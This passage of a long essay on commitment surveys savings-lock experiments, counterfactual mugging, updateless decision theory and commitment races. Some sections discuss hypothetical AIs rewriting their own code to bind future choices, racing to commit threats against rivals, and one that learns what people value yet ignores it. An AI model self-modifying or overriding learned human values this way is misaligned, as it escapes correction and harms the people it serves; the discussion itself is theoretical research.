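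A saver can set up a cap without government help. If she puts 0.444 of her wealth into an asset that pays the same return but can't be sold until later, she can spend at most 0.556 now. Amador and colleagues also apply their result to governments that know how valuable public services are this year but always want to spend more than voters would. Under the same condition, the best fiscal constitution is a simple ceiling on spending. This result is a better reason for a short constitutional list than any comparison with Peter drunk and Peter sober, because the government and voters only have to disagree, not be the same person.

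### Emergencies that someone can check

A cap chosen for ordinary needs can be terrible in a rare catastrophe. A need of 10 would call for spending 10/11, or 0.91, far above any cap in the table. But some catastrophes leave evidence, such as a hospital bill, that is much harder to fake than a feeling of urgency.

Halac and Yared's *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification* adds an auditor to the model. When audits are cheap enough, the best arrangement is a cap with an escape clause. The later self can spend anything up to the cap or ask for an audit. If the audit shows that the cap is holding her back badly enough, she gets the amount her need justifies. When audits are more expensive, auditing only medium-sized requests may be better. An escape clause resembles the release condition at Ulysses' mast because someone other than the bound person can check whether it applies. But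 it covers only emergencies that the saver and her bank thought of when they wrote it. Hammond extends Kreps's case for flexibility to events that nobody could have listed.

Another way to let people out is to charge them a penalty. This may be worth doing even though the saver loses the money, because a person in real need will pay and a person who is merely tempted may not. Amador and colleagues found that penalties can be part of the best arrangement if there are three possible needs and the middle one is rare, but they ruled penalties out when the condition on needs holds. Ambrus and Egorov (2012), in *Commitment-Flexibility Trade-Off and Withdrawal Penalties*, showed that this second claim was too strong. Amador and colleagues had assumed that the saver withdraws something in every period whatever her need, and without that assumption the best contract sometimes penalises people with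 high needs. The correction does not affect the worked example, where nobody would choose to spend nothing because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

John Beshears and colleagues asked American adults to divide a sum of money between two accounts. One allowed withdrawals at any time. The other charged 10 percent for early withdrawals, charged 20 percent, or forbade them, depending on the group. When both accounts paid the same interest, the restricted account attracted the most money when it forbade early withdrawals. One would expect this of people who know they will be tempted, and Beshears and colleagues show that it can be true even if those people also face emergencies. When the restricted account paid more interest than the free one, its strictness didn't affect how much people put in it. So the sample probably also included people who either weren't tempted or didn't know that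 they were. The amounts were modest, and a participant who locked up all the money could presumably still pay a doctor from other savings.

### A locked account in the Philippines

The best-known field test used people's own savings. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a rural bank on Mindanao. They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients, whom they had randomly assigned to three groups. The bank offered one group a new account called SEED, visited the second to encourage them to save in their ordinary accounts, and left the third alone.

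A client who opened a SEED account chose either a date or an amount, and couldn't withdraw her money until she reached it. The account paid the same 4 percent interest as an ordinary one, so the lock was its only attraction. She could withdraw early for illness, a death in the family, or a move out of the area, but the bank asked for a hospital bill, a death certificate or an official document. After six months nobody had used this exception. Most clients also paid a small fee for a money box that only the bank could unlock, although they could easily have broken it open.

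The bank offered the account to 710 people, and 202 of them, or 28 percent, opened one. Nearly half of those 202 were saving for a celebration such as Christmas or a birthday. The survey had asked everyone to choose between smaller sums soon and larger sums later. Women who were impatient about today but patient about a choice six months away were 15.8 percentage points more likely to open an account than other women. For men, the difference was small and could easily have been due to chance.

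After a year, the people who received the offer had increased their savings by 411 pesos more than the people the bank left alone. The difference was only about $8, but it equaled 81 percent of their starting savings. The estimate is imprecise, and the average gain over the group that received only encouragement could be zero. The result is clearer for the share of people whose savings grew by more than a fifth, a measure less sensitive to a few large savers. That share was 6.4 percentage points higher with the SEED offer than with encouragement alone.

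The account restricted withdrawals but didn't require clients to make further deposits. Half the accounts never held more than the minimum opening deposit of 100 pesos. The bank also offered automatic transfers from clients' other accounts, which would have bound them further, but only two people accepted. But 110 of the accounts with a set date reached it within the year, and all but one of their owners left the money in. Some chose to keep it locked even though they had saved enough to qualify for a better interest rate elsewhere.

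They may not all have been guarding against themselves. A woman may want to keep savings away from her husband or relatives, just as some of the constitution-makers Elster describes wanted to bind other people. Ashraf and colleagues found little sign of this, since married women were, if anything, less likely than single women to open an account. But most single women in the region live with their extended families, so they may have had relatives to hide money from.

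### Changing one's mind for a good reason

A person who drops a savings plan may have given in to temptation or learned something, and the behaviour looks the same either way. Casari (2009), in *Pre-commitment and flexibility in a time decision experiment*, tried to separate the two by looking at what people want before they change their minds. Someone who expects temptation should be willing to give up options in advance, while someone who expects new information should want to keep them.

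Casari's subjects chose between rewards at different times, and could either commit themselves or stay flexible. About two-thirds didn't fit the standard model of discounting at a constant rate. Some wanted commitment and some wanted flexibility, but commitment was common enough for Casari to favour temptation as the explanation. In *Choice reversal without temptation*, Casari and Dragone (2015) asked people for a plan and then followed them over several dates. Many again changed their minds, but this time the researchers found a demand for flexibility, and concluded that something besides impatience and temptation was behind these changes.

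Evidence from rural Malawi suggests that temptation matters more than emergencies. Giné, Goldberg and colleagues (2016) let people decide how to spread future payments over time and later let them revise the decision. People moved more money towards the present if an earlier survey had found them especially impatient about immediate rewards, or if the first payment was close. Household shocks, such as emergencies, explained little. Personal data seems to be different. In an online experiment reported in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, Cofone (2026) let people choose between binding themselves and staying flexible about what they disclosed, and they tended to prefer flexibility. He argues that people who give away data they say they care about are mostly unsure of the risks, not weak-willed, and that they need a right to take it back.

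These results don't contradict each other, since in the model the right boundary depends on the person and the decision. But they make it hard to recommend one arrangement to everybody.

### Savers who misjudge themselves

To choose the right menu, the planner has to know how strongly her later self will be tempted. People who ask for commitment may not know this. John, in *When Commitment Fails*, studied another Philippine savings product, in which clients promised regular deposits and chose their own penalty for missing them. Fifty-five percent defaulted, most likely because they had chosen penalties too small to keep them to the plan. People who seemed to understand their own temptation were less likely to sign up.

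Mariana Carrera and colleagues raised a more basic doubt in *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), a study of 1,248 gym members. Many members accepted contracts that penalised them for going too seldom, but about half of them also accepted contracts that penalised them for going too often, and it is hard to see how one person could need both. Whether people accepted had little to do with how tempted they were, or thought they were. When the researchers gave members information that made them more aware of this temptation, fewer wanted the contracts.

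The example with two needs shows how much such mistakes can matter. Suppose the saver sets up one of the four arrangements believing that her later self puts a weight of 0.8 on the future. The columns show the planner's average if that belief is right and if the true weight is lower.

| What the planner allows | True weight 0.8 | True weight 0.5 | True weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | −1.330 | −1.429 | −1.641 |
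| Anything up to 0.6 | −1.323 | −1.361 | −1.427 |
| Only 1/3 or 0.6 | −1.319 | −1.427 | −1.427 |
| Only 0.5 | −1.386 | −1.386 | −1.386 |

If she is right about how easily her later self is tempted, the two-item menu is best, but only slightly better than the cap (first column). If her later self is more easily tempted than she thinks, the menu fails badly, because she will take 0.6 even when her need is low. The cap does best in that case (second column), which is a good practical reason to prefer it.

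Fixing the amount at 0.5 is total commitment for this decision. It is consistent, and any bank could carry it out. It is the worst of the four options if the saver has judged herself correctly, and in the second column it is still worth less than the cap. But its value is the same in every column, because the later self has no choice to make. Someone who has no idea how weak she will be, or who knows precisely what she will need, therefore has a reason to bind herself completely. Most savers have a fair idea of their weaknesses and a poor idea of next year's emergencies, so neither reason applies to them.

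## The coin already tossed: choosing every act from one's starting beliefs

The saver needs a lock because her later self will want something different. A person whose wants never change can also have reason to bind herself, if she will learn something that makes a good plan look pointless. The standard example, given here with a smaller prize, is from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009).

Omega is an imaginary being that never lies and predicts people's choices almost perfectly. It tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks a woman for $100 and gives her nothing in return. If it lands tails, Omega gives her $1,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on heads. She hears about the game only after the coin has landed heads, when Omega asks for the money. She will never meet Omega again.

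Paying looks absurd, since she would lose $100 and get nothing for it. But if she had known about the game before the toss, a commitment to pay on heads would have been worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $1,000 = $450,

against nothing for a refusal. In Nesov's version the prize is $10,000 and the commitment is worth $4,950. Nesov points out that, with warning, she could have signed a contract that would cost her $1,000 if she refused Omega. As it is, she has had no chance to sign anything.

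Omega doesn't have to be a perfect predictor for paying to be the better policy. If it predicts correctly with probability a, someone who would pay can expect 500a − 50 dollars and someone who would refuse can expect 500(1 − a) dollars, so paying is better whenever a is above 0.55.

The case for paying is weaker here than in the desert. The man at his front door is alive because he is someone who pays, but the woman has gained nothing from being that way and never will. Paying leaves her $100 worse off than if she had never had the policy, so by Gauthier's test she should refuse, as his unlucky farmer should. Bratman's planner would regret paying. The AI researcher Abram Demski, in *Two Types of Updatelessness*, separates such cases by who gains. Sometimes people do better for themselves in their actual situation by deciding as an earlier self would have wished. In counterfactual mugging,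 the gain goes to another possible self, whom the woman no longer believes in.

A symmetrical version of the game removes luck. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks the agent for $100, then pays her $1,000 if it predicts that she would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent who always pays gains $900 for certain, while one who considers only the actual toss refuses either way and gets nothing. This is a good reason to think that the outcome that didn't happen can matter to the choice, but it doesn't settle the original case, where an agent who pays after seeing heads loses money.

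### Deciding as if the coin were still in the air

An updateless agent would pay Omega without having promised anything. Wei Dai first described such an agent in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). The name "updateless decision theory" came later, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*.

Dai imagines an AI that knows its own program and receives a string of data containing all its memories and observations. An ordinary agent would use the data to rule out some possible worlds and adjust the probabilities of the rest. Dai's agent skips this step. When it sees heads and Omega asks for money, it reasons roughly like this:

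1. It takes the ways the world might go, with the weights it gave them at the start. Here there is a heads world and a tails world, with a weight of one half each.
2. It considers one possible response to its data, such as "pay".
3. It works out what happens in each world if its program gives this response. In the heads world it loses $100. In the tails world Omega is predicting the same program, so the same response earns $1,000.
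4. It does the same for "refuse", and gives the response with the higher weighted total.

The tails world stays in the calculation even though the agent can see that the coin landed heads.

Dai later improved the theory, and McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out both versions. In the improved one, the agent considers every function f that assigns an output to each possible input, and gives it the value

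EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E).

The sum runs over the possible histories E of the world. M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent follows f, and U(E) is how good E is. The agent does this calculation before it receives any input and picks the best function. After that, as long as it remembers the function, it only has to look up what to do and never has to calculate an expected value again.

Such a function is a policy, the closest thing in decision theory to total commitment. Savage's agent also chooses one policy for his whole life. But what happens to him after one event never depends on what he would have done after another, so he would act the same way if he revised his beliefs and decided afresh each day. Omega creates that dependence, so the two ways of deciding can lead to different acts.

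The policy also settles whether the agent may revise it. The agent would judge any proposed revision by its starting beliefs, which it already used to choose the policy. This doesn't conflict with the result that an agent can bind its whole future only once, because an updateless agent removes no options from its later menus. The woman could keep her $100, but if she is updateless, she gets the same answer every time she works out what to do.

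The orthodox reply is the one Parfit gave about the desert. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, discusses a closely related theory by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who judge whether a pattern of behaviour is rational by how good it is for the agent. One of their cases has two transparent boxes. The small one holds $1,000, and a predictor puts $1 million in the large one only if it expects the agent to leave the small one behind. Schwarz thinks it is rational to take both, since that always brings in $1,000 more, but accepts that almost everyone who irrationally takes only the large box leaves with $1 million. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore cite the one-boxers' wealth in support of their theory. But a woman who has just paid Omega is poorer than one who refused, and paying is better only on average over both sides of the coin.

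### One vow to cover everything

Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* tries to keep the advice of updateless theories without calling the acts they recommend rational. (LessWrong is the web forum where much of this work appeared.) Suppose Omega threatens to publish an embarrassing secret unless the victim pays $100. Making the threat takes Omega some effort, so it threatens only people it expects to pay. Everyone agrees that a person should commit in advance to not paying, if she can, because then Omega won't threaten her.

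Many situations have this structure, and nobody can prepare for each one separately. Schmied therefore suggests making a single vow now to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. He calls this the "great commitment" and considers it good by definition. A person who has made it pays Omega after heads and ignores the blackmail, but can still believe that paying is irrational. In effect, the vow extends Parfit's rational irrationality to every case. Schmied thinks people can make such a vow, much as they can decide at night to get up early and then do so even when they don't feel like it.

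He tests the vow on a case he adapts from the philosopher William MacAskill. The last person in the universe faces two transparent boxes and has to take one. The right-hand box will cover his living room in glitter, which takes hours to clean up. The left-hand box is empty or holds a bomb that will burn him slowly to death. Omega, now long dead, predicted what he would do if he saw a bomb on the left, and put one there only if it predicted that he would take the right-hand box. Omega gets this wrong once in 10<sup>24</sup> times. The person sees a bomb in the left-hand box.

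| What he does if he sees a bomb | Omega predicts correctly | Omega gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the left-hand box | No bomb, no glitter | He burns to death |
| Takes the right-hand box | Hours of cleaning | The left-hand box is empty |

Before Omega made its prediction, he would have compared a few hours of cleaning with a chance of one in 10<sup>24</sup> of burning to death. Suppose he has 50 years left, about 438,000 hours, and thinks that burning to death is a billion times worse than losing them. The risk is then as bad as losing

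438,000 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 10<sup>−24</sup> ≈ 4 × 10<sup>−10</sup> hours,

or less than two millionths of a second. So he would have committed himself to the left-hand box, and under the vow he takes it and burns.

In Schmied's version, the man weeps, reaches for the other box and finds that he can't betray his past self. MacAskill regards the same verdict as a decisive objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, and Schwarz, as Schmied reports, calls it "insane". The man gains nothing by dying, since nobody will ever predict him again. But the vow is consistent, and he can keep it. Its only fault is that it is terrible for him in a case he had every reason to think would never arise.

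Much of the horror comes from the fact that he must trust the description of Omega completely. Schmied remarks that in real life a person who saw the bomb should wonder whether he had gone mad. An updateless agent can allow for such doubts in advance. If the man's starting beliefs included even a one-in-ten-thousand chance that someone would put a bomb on the left whatever Omega predicted, choosing the left would shorten his life by about 44 hours on average, before counting the pain. That is worse than the cleaning, so by the same theory he should take the glitter.

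He could also make a smaller vow, with an exception for choices that would kill him. In the bomb case, the exception only means he has to do some cleaning. It would hurt him more if a blackmailer threatened his life instead of his reputation, because the blackmailer could then count on him to pay. Calling the great commitment good by definition hides this comparison between it and the smaller vow. It is trivially good to do what it would have been good to commit to, but which commitments are good depends on what he believes about the predictors he will meet.

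### Why the positions in between are unstable

Most of the cases so far favour binding some choices and leaving others open. Between an agent that never updates and one that always does, there are infinitely many that update on some kinds of information and not on others. However, according to Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updatelessness, only complete updatelessness is dynamically stable.

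Suppose an agent ignores what it learns about coins but responds to what it learns about dice. It pays Omega after an unlucky toss, but if Omega uses a die, it refuses after an unlucky roll. Before the roll, it can see that it would do better on average if it were bound to pay, so it will accept a binding contract or a way to rewrite its own program if someone offers one. Any agent that will update on something can face such an offer, so if it can change itself, it has a reason to move towards updating on nothing. One participant in the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness* concludes that studying theories between updating on everything and updating on nothing is a waste of time, because an AI won't keep them for long.

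The planner in the savings example did best with a cap or a short menu and had no wish to tighten it, but here an agent that has partly bound itself has a continuing reason to bind itself further.

Soto's standard is stricter than ordinary dynamic consistency. A sophisticated chooser meets the ordinary standard, because she predicts that she won't pay after heads and then refuses as planned, but she fails Soto's because she would still want to bind herself to pay if she could.

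An agent that starts out badly mistaken and never updates is still perfectly stable in this sense. The pressure to bind itself also applies only to what the agent has yet to learn. An agent that rewrites itself at noon wants to be bound with respect to everything it might learn after noon, but if it already knows how a coin landed at eleven, it has no reason to start caring about the case where the coin landed the other way. It will therefore freeze whatever beliefs it has when it first gets the chance to rewrite itself.

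### When thinking is learning

So far the woman has learned about the coin by looking at it. Now suppose Omega uses the trillionth digit of pi instead. If the digit is even, Omega asks for $100. If it is odd, Omega pays her $1,000, provided she would have paid had it been even. She needs some assurance that Omega didn't pick an even digit on purpose, for instance by naming the position herself at random before she hears about the game. With that assurance, she considers odd and even equally likely, and committing to pay is again worth $450.

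The difference is that she can find out the digit just by thinking. Once she has calculated that it is even, she knows that a world in which it is odd was never possible. If she still gives that world half the weight in her decision, it is unclear where she should stop. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) argues that consistency seems to require an agent to keep paying even when the answer looks as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4. A reply there objects that the game isn't well defined when it depends on a mathematical fact. If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what she would do if that same digit were even, and the answer may depend on how Omega does this.

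Demski thinks the difficulty is deciding how much mathematics the starting beliefs should contain. The agent must know little enough to pay but enough to understand the game. He asks what should happen if Omega bets on whether some large number is prime and the agent knows several quick tests for primality. In an invented example, Omega names a 100-digit number, asks for $100 if it isn't prime, and pays $20,000 if it is, provided the agent would have paid if it weren't.

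| What the agent takes into account | Chance that the number is prime | Value of a commitment to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it could be either | 1 in 2 | $9,950 |
| About 1 in 230 numbers of this length is prime | 1 in 230 | −$13 |
| The last digit is 7, which rules out 2 and 5 as divisors | 1 in 92 | $118 |
| The digits add up to a multiple of 3 | 0 | −$100 |

Each row after the first takes one more fact into account, and the right policy changes each time. Working out the last two facts takes only school arithmetic. Demski sees no obvious line between taking too much into account and taking too little.

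Another participant in that discussion tried to make the problem precise by imagining an agent that can find only short proofs. Omega can find longer ones, long enough to simulate the agent, and proving the value of the digit takes a longer proof still. The agent pays. But it also can't prove that the digit is hard to calculate, so for all it can prove, the answer may be easy to find. As a result, it never fully works out what would follow if it refused, which is partly why it pays. Someone else suggested that an agent could guess from experience that a problem is hard, as cryptographers do. Even then, it would have to decide how long to think before fixing its policy. A policy fixed too early may be terrible, but if the agent thinks for too long, it will know the digit.

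### Knowing something and acting on it

Soto concludes from the example of the digit that agents face what he calls a fundamental trade-off, which arises separately for each piece of information. They have good reasons to learn mathematics, as they do to look at free evidence, because they can rarely predict what will be useful. But if what they learn changes what they do, they lose the advantage of coordinating with the selves they would have been had the facts been different.

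An agent gains nothing by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use, because that decision either depends on the information or doesn't. Suppose the woman calculates the digit, finds that it is even, and then considers whether to use this fact when Omega comes. If she decides using everything she knows, she will use it, because it saves her $100. Omega can predict this, so she would not have received the $1,000 had the digit been odd. She could instead follow a rule, adopted before the calculation, to ignore the digit when dealing with Omega. But then her new knowledge plays no part in the decision to ignore it, and she is being updateless about the digit.

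The trade-off disappears if she can list the situations in advance. If she expects a quiz host to ask about the digit and Omega to bet on it, she can adopt the policy "tell the host the truth, and pay Omega regardless" and get the full benefit of both. The trade-off returns when she can't foresee where the knowledge will be useful and where acting on it will leave her worse off, as Hammond's village agency couldn't foresee the neighbours' water table.

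Yudkowsky objected that none of this is a reason to avoid information. For an updateless agent, learning means responding to what it finds out as its past self would have wanted. The agent may have to pass up the act that looks best given what it now knows, but it never accepted that standard. It should not need to stay ignorant unless another agent accepts a loss in order to punish it for knowing something.

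An example in Wei Dai's original proposal supports him. An urn holds five red and five white balls, and the agent must state the probability of red before each draw. The policy with the best average score is to answer with the share of red balls among those left, which is 5/10 at first and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. An agent that chose this policy at the start and never revised its beliefs would give the same answers as one that learned from every draw.

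Soto agreed, and said that his picture of an agent scared of information had been something of a caricature. The question is whether and how to let a future act depend on a future fact. An updateless agent has to settle this from its starting beliefs, and no rule gives the right answer for every set of starting beliefs. If those beliefs are wrong, the agent may see the evidence against them and still not act on it, because its policy gave that evidence no weight. Agents with different starting beliefs may also choose policies that clash, and some may rush to commit before they learn what the others are doing.

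Yudkowsky is right that knowledge is harmless and only the policy matters for an agent that can foresee what it may learn and judge what that would mean. Soto's point applies to all other agents. Thinking is a way of learning, so an agent that chooses its policy by thinking has to choose before it has finished working out which policy is best.

### An agent that learns what people value and ignores it

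*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) gives an example of starting beliefs that prevent an agent from acting on what it learns. People build a very capable AI and want it to find out what they value. They value only puppies or only rainbows, with equal probability, and the AI can tell which within three seconds of being switched on. A world full of rainbows is worth 100 to people who value rainbows. A world full of puppies is worth 90 to people who value puppies, because puppies are harder to make.

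The AI's best policy depends on whether these values concern only the actual world or also what would have happened in other possible worlds. Demski calls the second kind "nosy neighbors", a name he credits to another researcher. If people with such values love puppies, they also want puppies to exist in the world where people turned out to love rainbows. The columns show each policy's average value, judged from the AI's starting beliefs.

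| What the AI makes | Values cover only the actual world | Values cover both possible worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Whichever people turn out to value | 95 | 95 |
| Whichever people turn out not to value | 0 | 95 |

In the first column, the updateless AI does what anyone would hope, as in Dai's urn. In the second, it always fills the world with rainbows, even if it discovers within three seconds that people love puppies, because rainbows looked slightly better before it found that out.

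Demski's remedy treats the two hypotheses about human values as parties to a negotiation. If they fail to agree, each gets what it would have got from an AI that updates in the ordinary way. The AI looks for policies that improve on this for both and picks the one with the largest product of gains. In the second column, no policy can help one hypothesis without hurting the other, so each keeps the equivalent of one world. The average falls from 100 to 95, but people who love puppies no longer end up with nothing.

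One reader thought that always making rainbows was correct, because if people don't care which world gets what they value, the AI might as well make whichever takes fewer resources. Demski answered that this would be right if people had settled, half-and-half preferences, but that the even odds describe the AI's uncertainty about what they truly value, and that if they do love puppies, a universe of rainbows is an avoidable catastrophe. He also points out a gap in his remedy. If two of the hypotheses are exact opposites, nothing can benefit both, so the product of gains is never more than zero and the negotiation can't lead to even a change that would help all the others.

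### The lattice of partial commitments

To see how many positions lie between updating on everything and updating on nothing, Soto describes each one by a set of facts that the agent commits itself not to act on. For the woman, three such facts might be:

- p: how the coin landed
- q: whether the trillionth digit of pi is even
- r: whether someone has cancelled her dinner

An agent that ignores a set of facts is more updateless than one that ignores only some of them. There are eight commitments, and lines join those that differ by a single fact.

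```
              {p,q,r}            acts on none of the facts
             /   |   \
        {p,q}  {p,r}  {q,r}      acts on one
          |  \ /   \ /  |
          |  / \   / \  |
         {p}    {q}    {r}       acts on two
             \   |   /
                { }              acts on all of them
```

Mathematicians call such an arrangement a lattice. Unlike a simple scale, it can include commitments that can't be ranked against each other. If one agent ignores only the coin and another ignores only the digit, neither is more updateless overall.

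If the woman expects both of Omega's games and an ordinary evening out, she does best at {p,q}. There she pays Omega after an unlucky toss or an unlucky digit, and changes her plans if dinner is off. At the top of the diagram she would ignore the cancelled dinner too, like the man who walks home whatever he learns. So "completely updateless" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. At the top of the lattice it means that nothing the agent learns affects what it does, which is the weakest of the three senses of "binding everything". In Dai's theory it means choosing a complete policy from one's starting beliefs, and that policy can use any number of facts. An agent that is updateless in Dai's sense can stay at {p,q} indefinitely without wanting to move. Only agents that let their later selves decide which facts to use have a reason to bind themselves further.

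With n facts there are 2<sup>n</sup> commitments, or about 10<sup>30</sup> for a hundred facts. With an endless list of facts, most commitments can't be carried out by any agent, because an agent can carry one out only if some finite program specifies which facts to ignore. The program might be "ignore these five", "act only on these five", or a rule such as "ignore every digit of pi". Suppose we number all the programs that decide, for each fact on the list, whether to ignore it. We can then build a set of facts to ignore that includes fact 1 exactly when program 1 leaves it out, fact 2 exactly when program 2 leaves it out, and so on. This set differs from each program's set on the fact with that program's number, so no program describes it. Since the programs can be numbered but the sets can't, almost all the sets have no program.

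An agent can do without sets that nobody could describe. A more serious problem is that the agent never knows the full list of facts. It has never thought of some of them, and it may settle others just by considering them. What a program will do with a given fact is itself a fact, so an agent that studies a commitment before adopting it is already learning things it might have wanted to ignore.

Soto answers that agents can adopt a program for its general features without knowing every decision it will make, as people do whenever they trust a procedure. But they have to trade predictability against accuracy. A crude rule, such as ignoring any report that contains a certain word, is easy to predict but will often be wrong. A subtle one, such as having a copy of the agent read each report and decide, is hard to predict, and the copy sees everything that the agent meant not to act on.

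### Where to draw the line

One proposal is that an agent should update on what it works out by thinking but not on what it observes. Such an agent pays Omega after an unlucky coin toss but refuses after an unlucky digit of pi. It never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and it keeps the benefits of updatelessness in most realistic cases, since few people will ever be offered this kind of bet on pi.

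Soto doubts the line is sharp. If the woman works out the digit in her head, that counts as thinking. If she uses a calculator, she observes a number on a screen, and if she looks it up, she relies on someone else's calculation. Defenders of the proposal reply that one can define the line for any agent by separating the data it receives from the calculations it performs on them. This works for a program with clear inputs, but it means two agents can learn the same digit and treat it differently because only one of them used a calculator.

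Soto also worries that an agent which gives up this advantage may meet others that haven't. The proposal's defenders accept some of these losses but say the agent could make up for them with ordinary precommitments, such as building a second agent to deal with Omega. But it would have to do so before it had thought much about the matter. By Soto's own test the position is also unstable, because before the agent calculates the digit, it would welcome a contract that bound it to pay. It may still be the most sensible of the positions in between, since it at least specifies how much mathematics the agent's starting beliefs should contain, which is everything the agent has worked out.

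Demski's *Geometric UDT* treated facts about human values as special. In *coherent care*, he extends this idea to say that an agent should update only on facts that bear on what it cares about. He argues that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, and that good advice shouldn't set those decisions against each other. If the woman cares equally about how she fares on heads and on tails, her possible selves share a purpose and she should pay. If she cares only about what happens in the real world, she learns from the coin which world her purposes concern, and she may refuse without working against herself. An agent will update on everything if it treats every fact as bearing on what it cares about, and on nothing if it is certain what it cares about.

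In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Wei Dai (2023) observes that his theory assumes agents without "indexical" values, which give special importance to the agent's own place in the world, but people seem to have them. This explains why so many people feel no pull to pay. Dai says he is no longer sure the theory is even on the right track, and he lists how to be updateless about logic as an open question.

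Demski has not worked out all the details of his version, and he acknowledges that updateless theories have a drawback. They require starting beliefs as well as present ones, whereas their rivals judge each act by the agent's present beliefs alone. Someone then has to say what the starting beliefs are for an agent that began as an infant or a randomly initialised program. In Demski's version, the agent also needs a view, before it has learned anything, about which facts could change what it cares about.

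## Two drivers who each commit first

An updateless agent gains from being predictable, because others adjust to the policy they expect it to follow. But the others may be trying to gain in the same way. Game theorists study this conflict with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers, Alice and Bob, head towards each other on a narrow road and each can swerve or go straight. The table gives the value of each outcome, first to Alice and then to Bob. The numbers follow *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023), except for the −0.5 for both swerving, which is invented.

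| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | −0.5, −0.5 | −1, 0 |
| Alice goes straight | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

Each driver wants to go straight if the other will swerve, and to swerve if the other will go straight. Alice can therefore win by throwing her steering wheel out of the window while Bob is watching. She can then only go straight, so Bob's best reply is to swerve, which gives her 0 and him −1. She has bound herself in the crudest way, to one act whatever she learns, and she does better than if she had kept her options open.

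Bob can throw out his wheel too. If he does so at the same moment, before either of them has seen what the other is doing, they crash and both get −10. Suppose Alice thinks there is a chance c that Bob is throwing out his wheel unseen, and that they will both swerve if neither of them commits. Throwing out hers is worth −10c on average. Keeping it is worth

−1 × c − 0.5 × (1 − c) = −0.5 − 0.5c.

Throwing out the steering wheel is better than waiting if c, the chance that the other driver also throws theirs out, is below 1/19, or about 5 percent. The race to commit is therefore a second game of Chicken, played before the first. If each driver is at least 95 percent sure that the other will wait, both throw out their wheels and they crash.

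### Committing before thinking

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) extends this to all agents that choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Kokotajlo calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they have enough of a reputation to protect. When two such agents meet, the one that commits first can largely dictate what the other does.

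"First" here refers to the order in which agents learn about each other, not the time at which they act. If Alice works out at breakfast that Bob will throw out his steering wheel that afternoon, she is already adjusting to him. She would have been safer committing before she thought about him at all. More thought might improve her plan, but it might also reveal a commitment of Bob's that she will then give way to. Kokotajlo expects agents in this position to commit much sooner than would otherwise be best. Each agent gains by committing before the others, even though they would all be better off if everyone thought for longer.

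He imagines two AIs that think briefly about bullying and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts as bullying any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution, which is the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Both rules are respectable, but they can give different divisions. To add numbers to his example, suppose the AIs have 100 hours of computer time to divide and the second can use at most 50.

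| Rule | First AI gets | Second AI gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 50 | 50 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 66.7 | 33.3 |

If the first AI has adopted the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and the second has adopted Nash, they ask for 116.7 hours between them. Each sees the other as a bully, and each has made itself unable to back down. They could have avoided the fight by comparing definitions before committing.

Kokotajlo isn't certain that this is a big problem. Threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people today, but he argues that they may not be rare among AIs, because people find it hard to bind themselves, whereas an AI may only have to alter its code. When a friend of his was a toddler, she used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. He points out how badly that could have gone if she had been able to make any commitment she liked. He resolved to be updateless when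 he first heard of the idea, and is now glad that he couldn't really commit to anything.

Since commitments influence only those who know about them, an agent can sometimes protect itself by staying ignorant. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, describe a gang that kills shopkeepers who offer too little protection money, so that the next shopkeeper will offer more. If the shopkeepers all erase their memories together, in front of the gang, killing no longer builds the gang's reputation, and they can all offer less. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) applies a similar idea to artificial superintelligence (ASI). It proposes that an AI could resist a rival's influence by not simulating the rival until after making its own commitment. Within days the post's author found a potentially fatal flaw and retreated to the weaker claim that the method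 stops a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster. Ignorance protects the shopkeepers because the gang remembers everything and can adapt to them. If two drivers both refuse to look until they have committed, neither can adapt to the other, and they are no better off than if they had both thrown out their steering wheels at the same moment.

### When two rules define no outcome

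Two fixed acts always produce an outcome, even if it is a crash. So do two policies that respond only to moves already made. But drivers who can predict each other may try to respond to what the other is choosing now:

1. Alice does whatever Bob does.
2. Bob does the opposite of whatever Alice does.

Suppose Alice commits to doing whatever Bob does, and Bob commits to doing the opposite of what Alice does. If Bob goes straight, Alice goes straight too, so Bob must swerve. If he swerves, Alice swerves, so he must go straight. No pair of acts fits both rules. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) point out this problem in *A commitment folk theorem* and give a commercial example. Two shops each advertise an item at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. Each shop's price would then have to be $50 below the other's.

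| Alice's rule | Bob's rule | Outcomes that fit both rules |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight | Do the opposite | One: Alice goes straight, Bob swerves |
| Do the same | Do the same | Two: both swerve, or both go straight |
| Do the opposite | Do the opposite | Two: either one swerves and the other doesn't |
| Do the same | Do the opposite | None |

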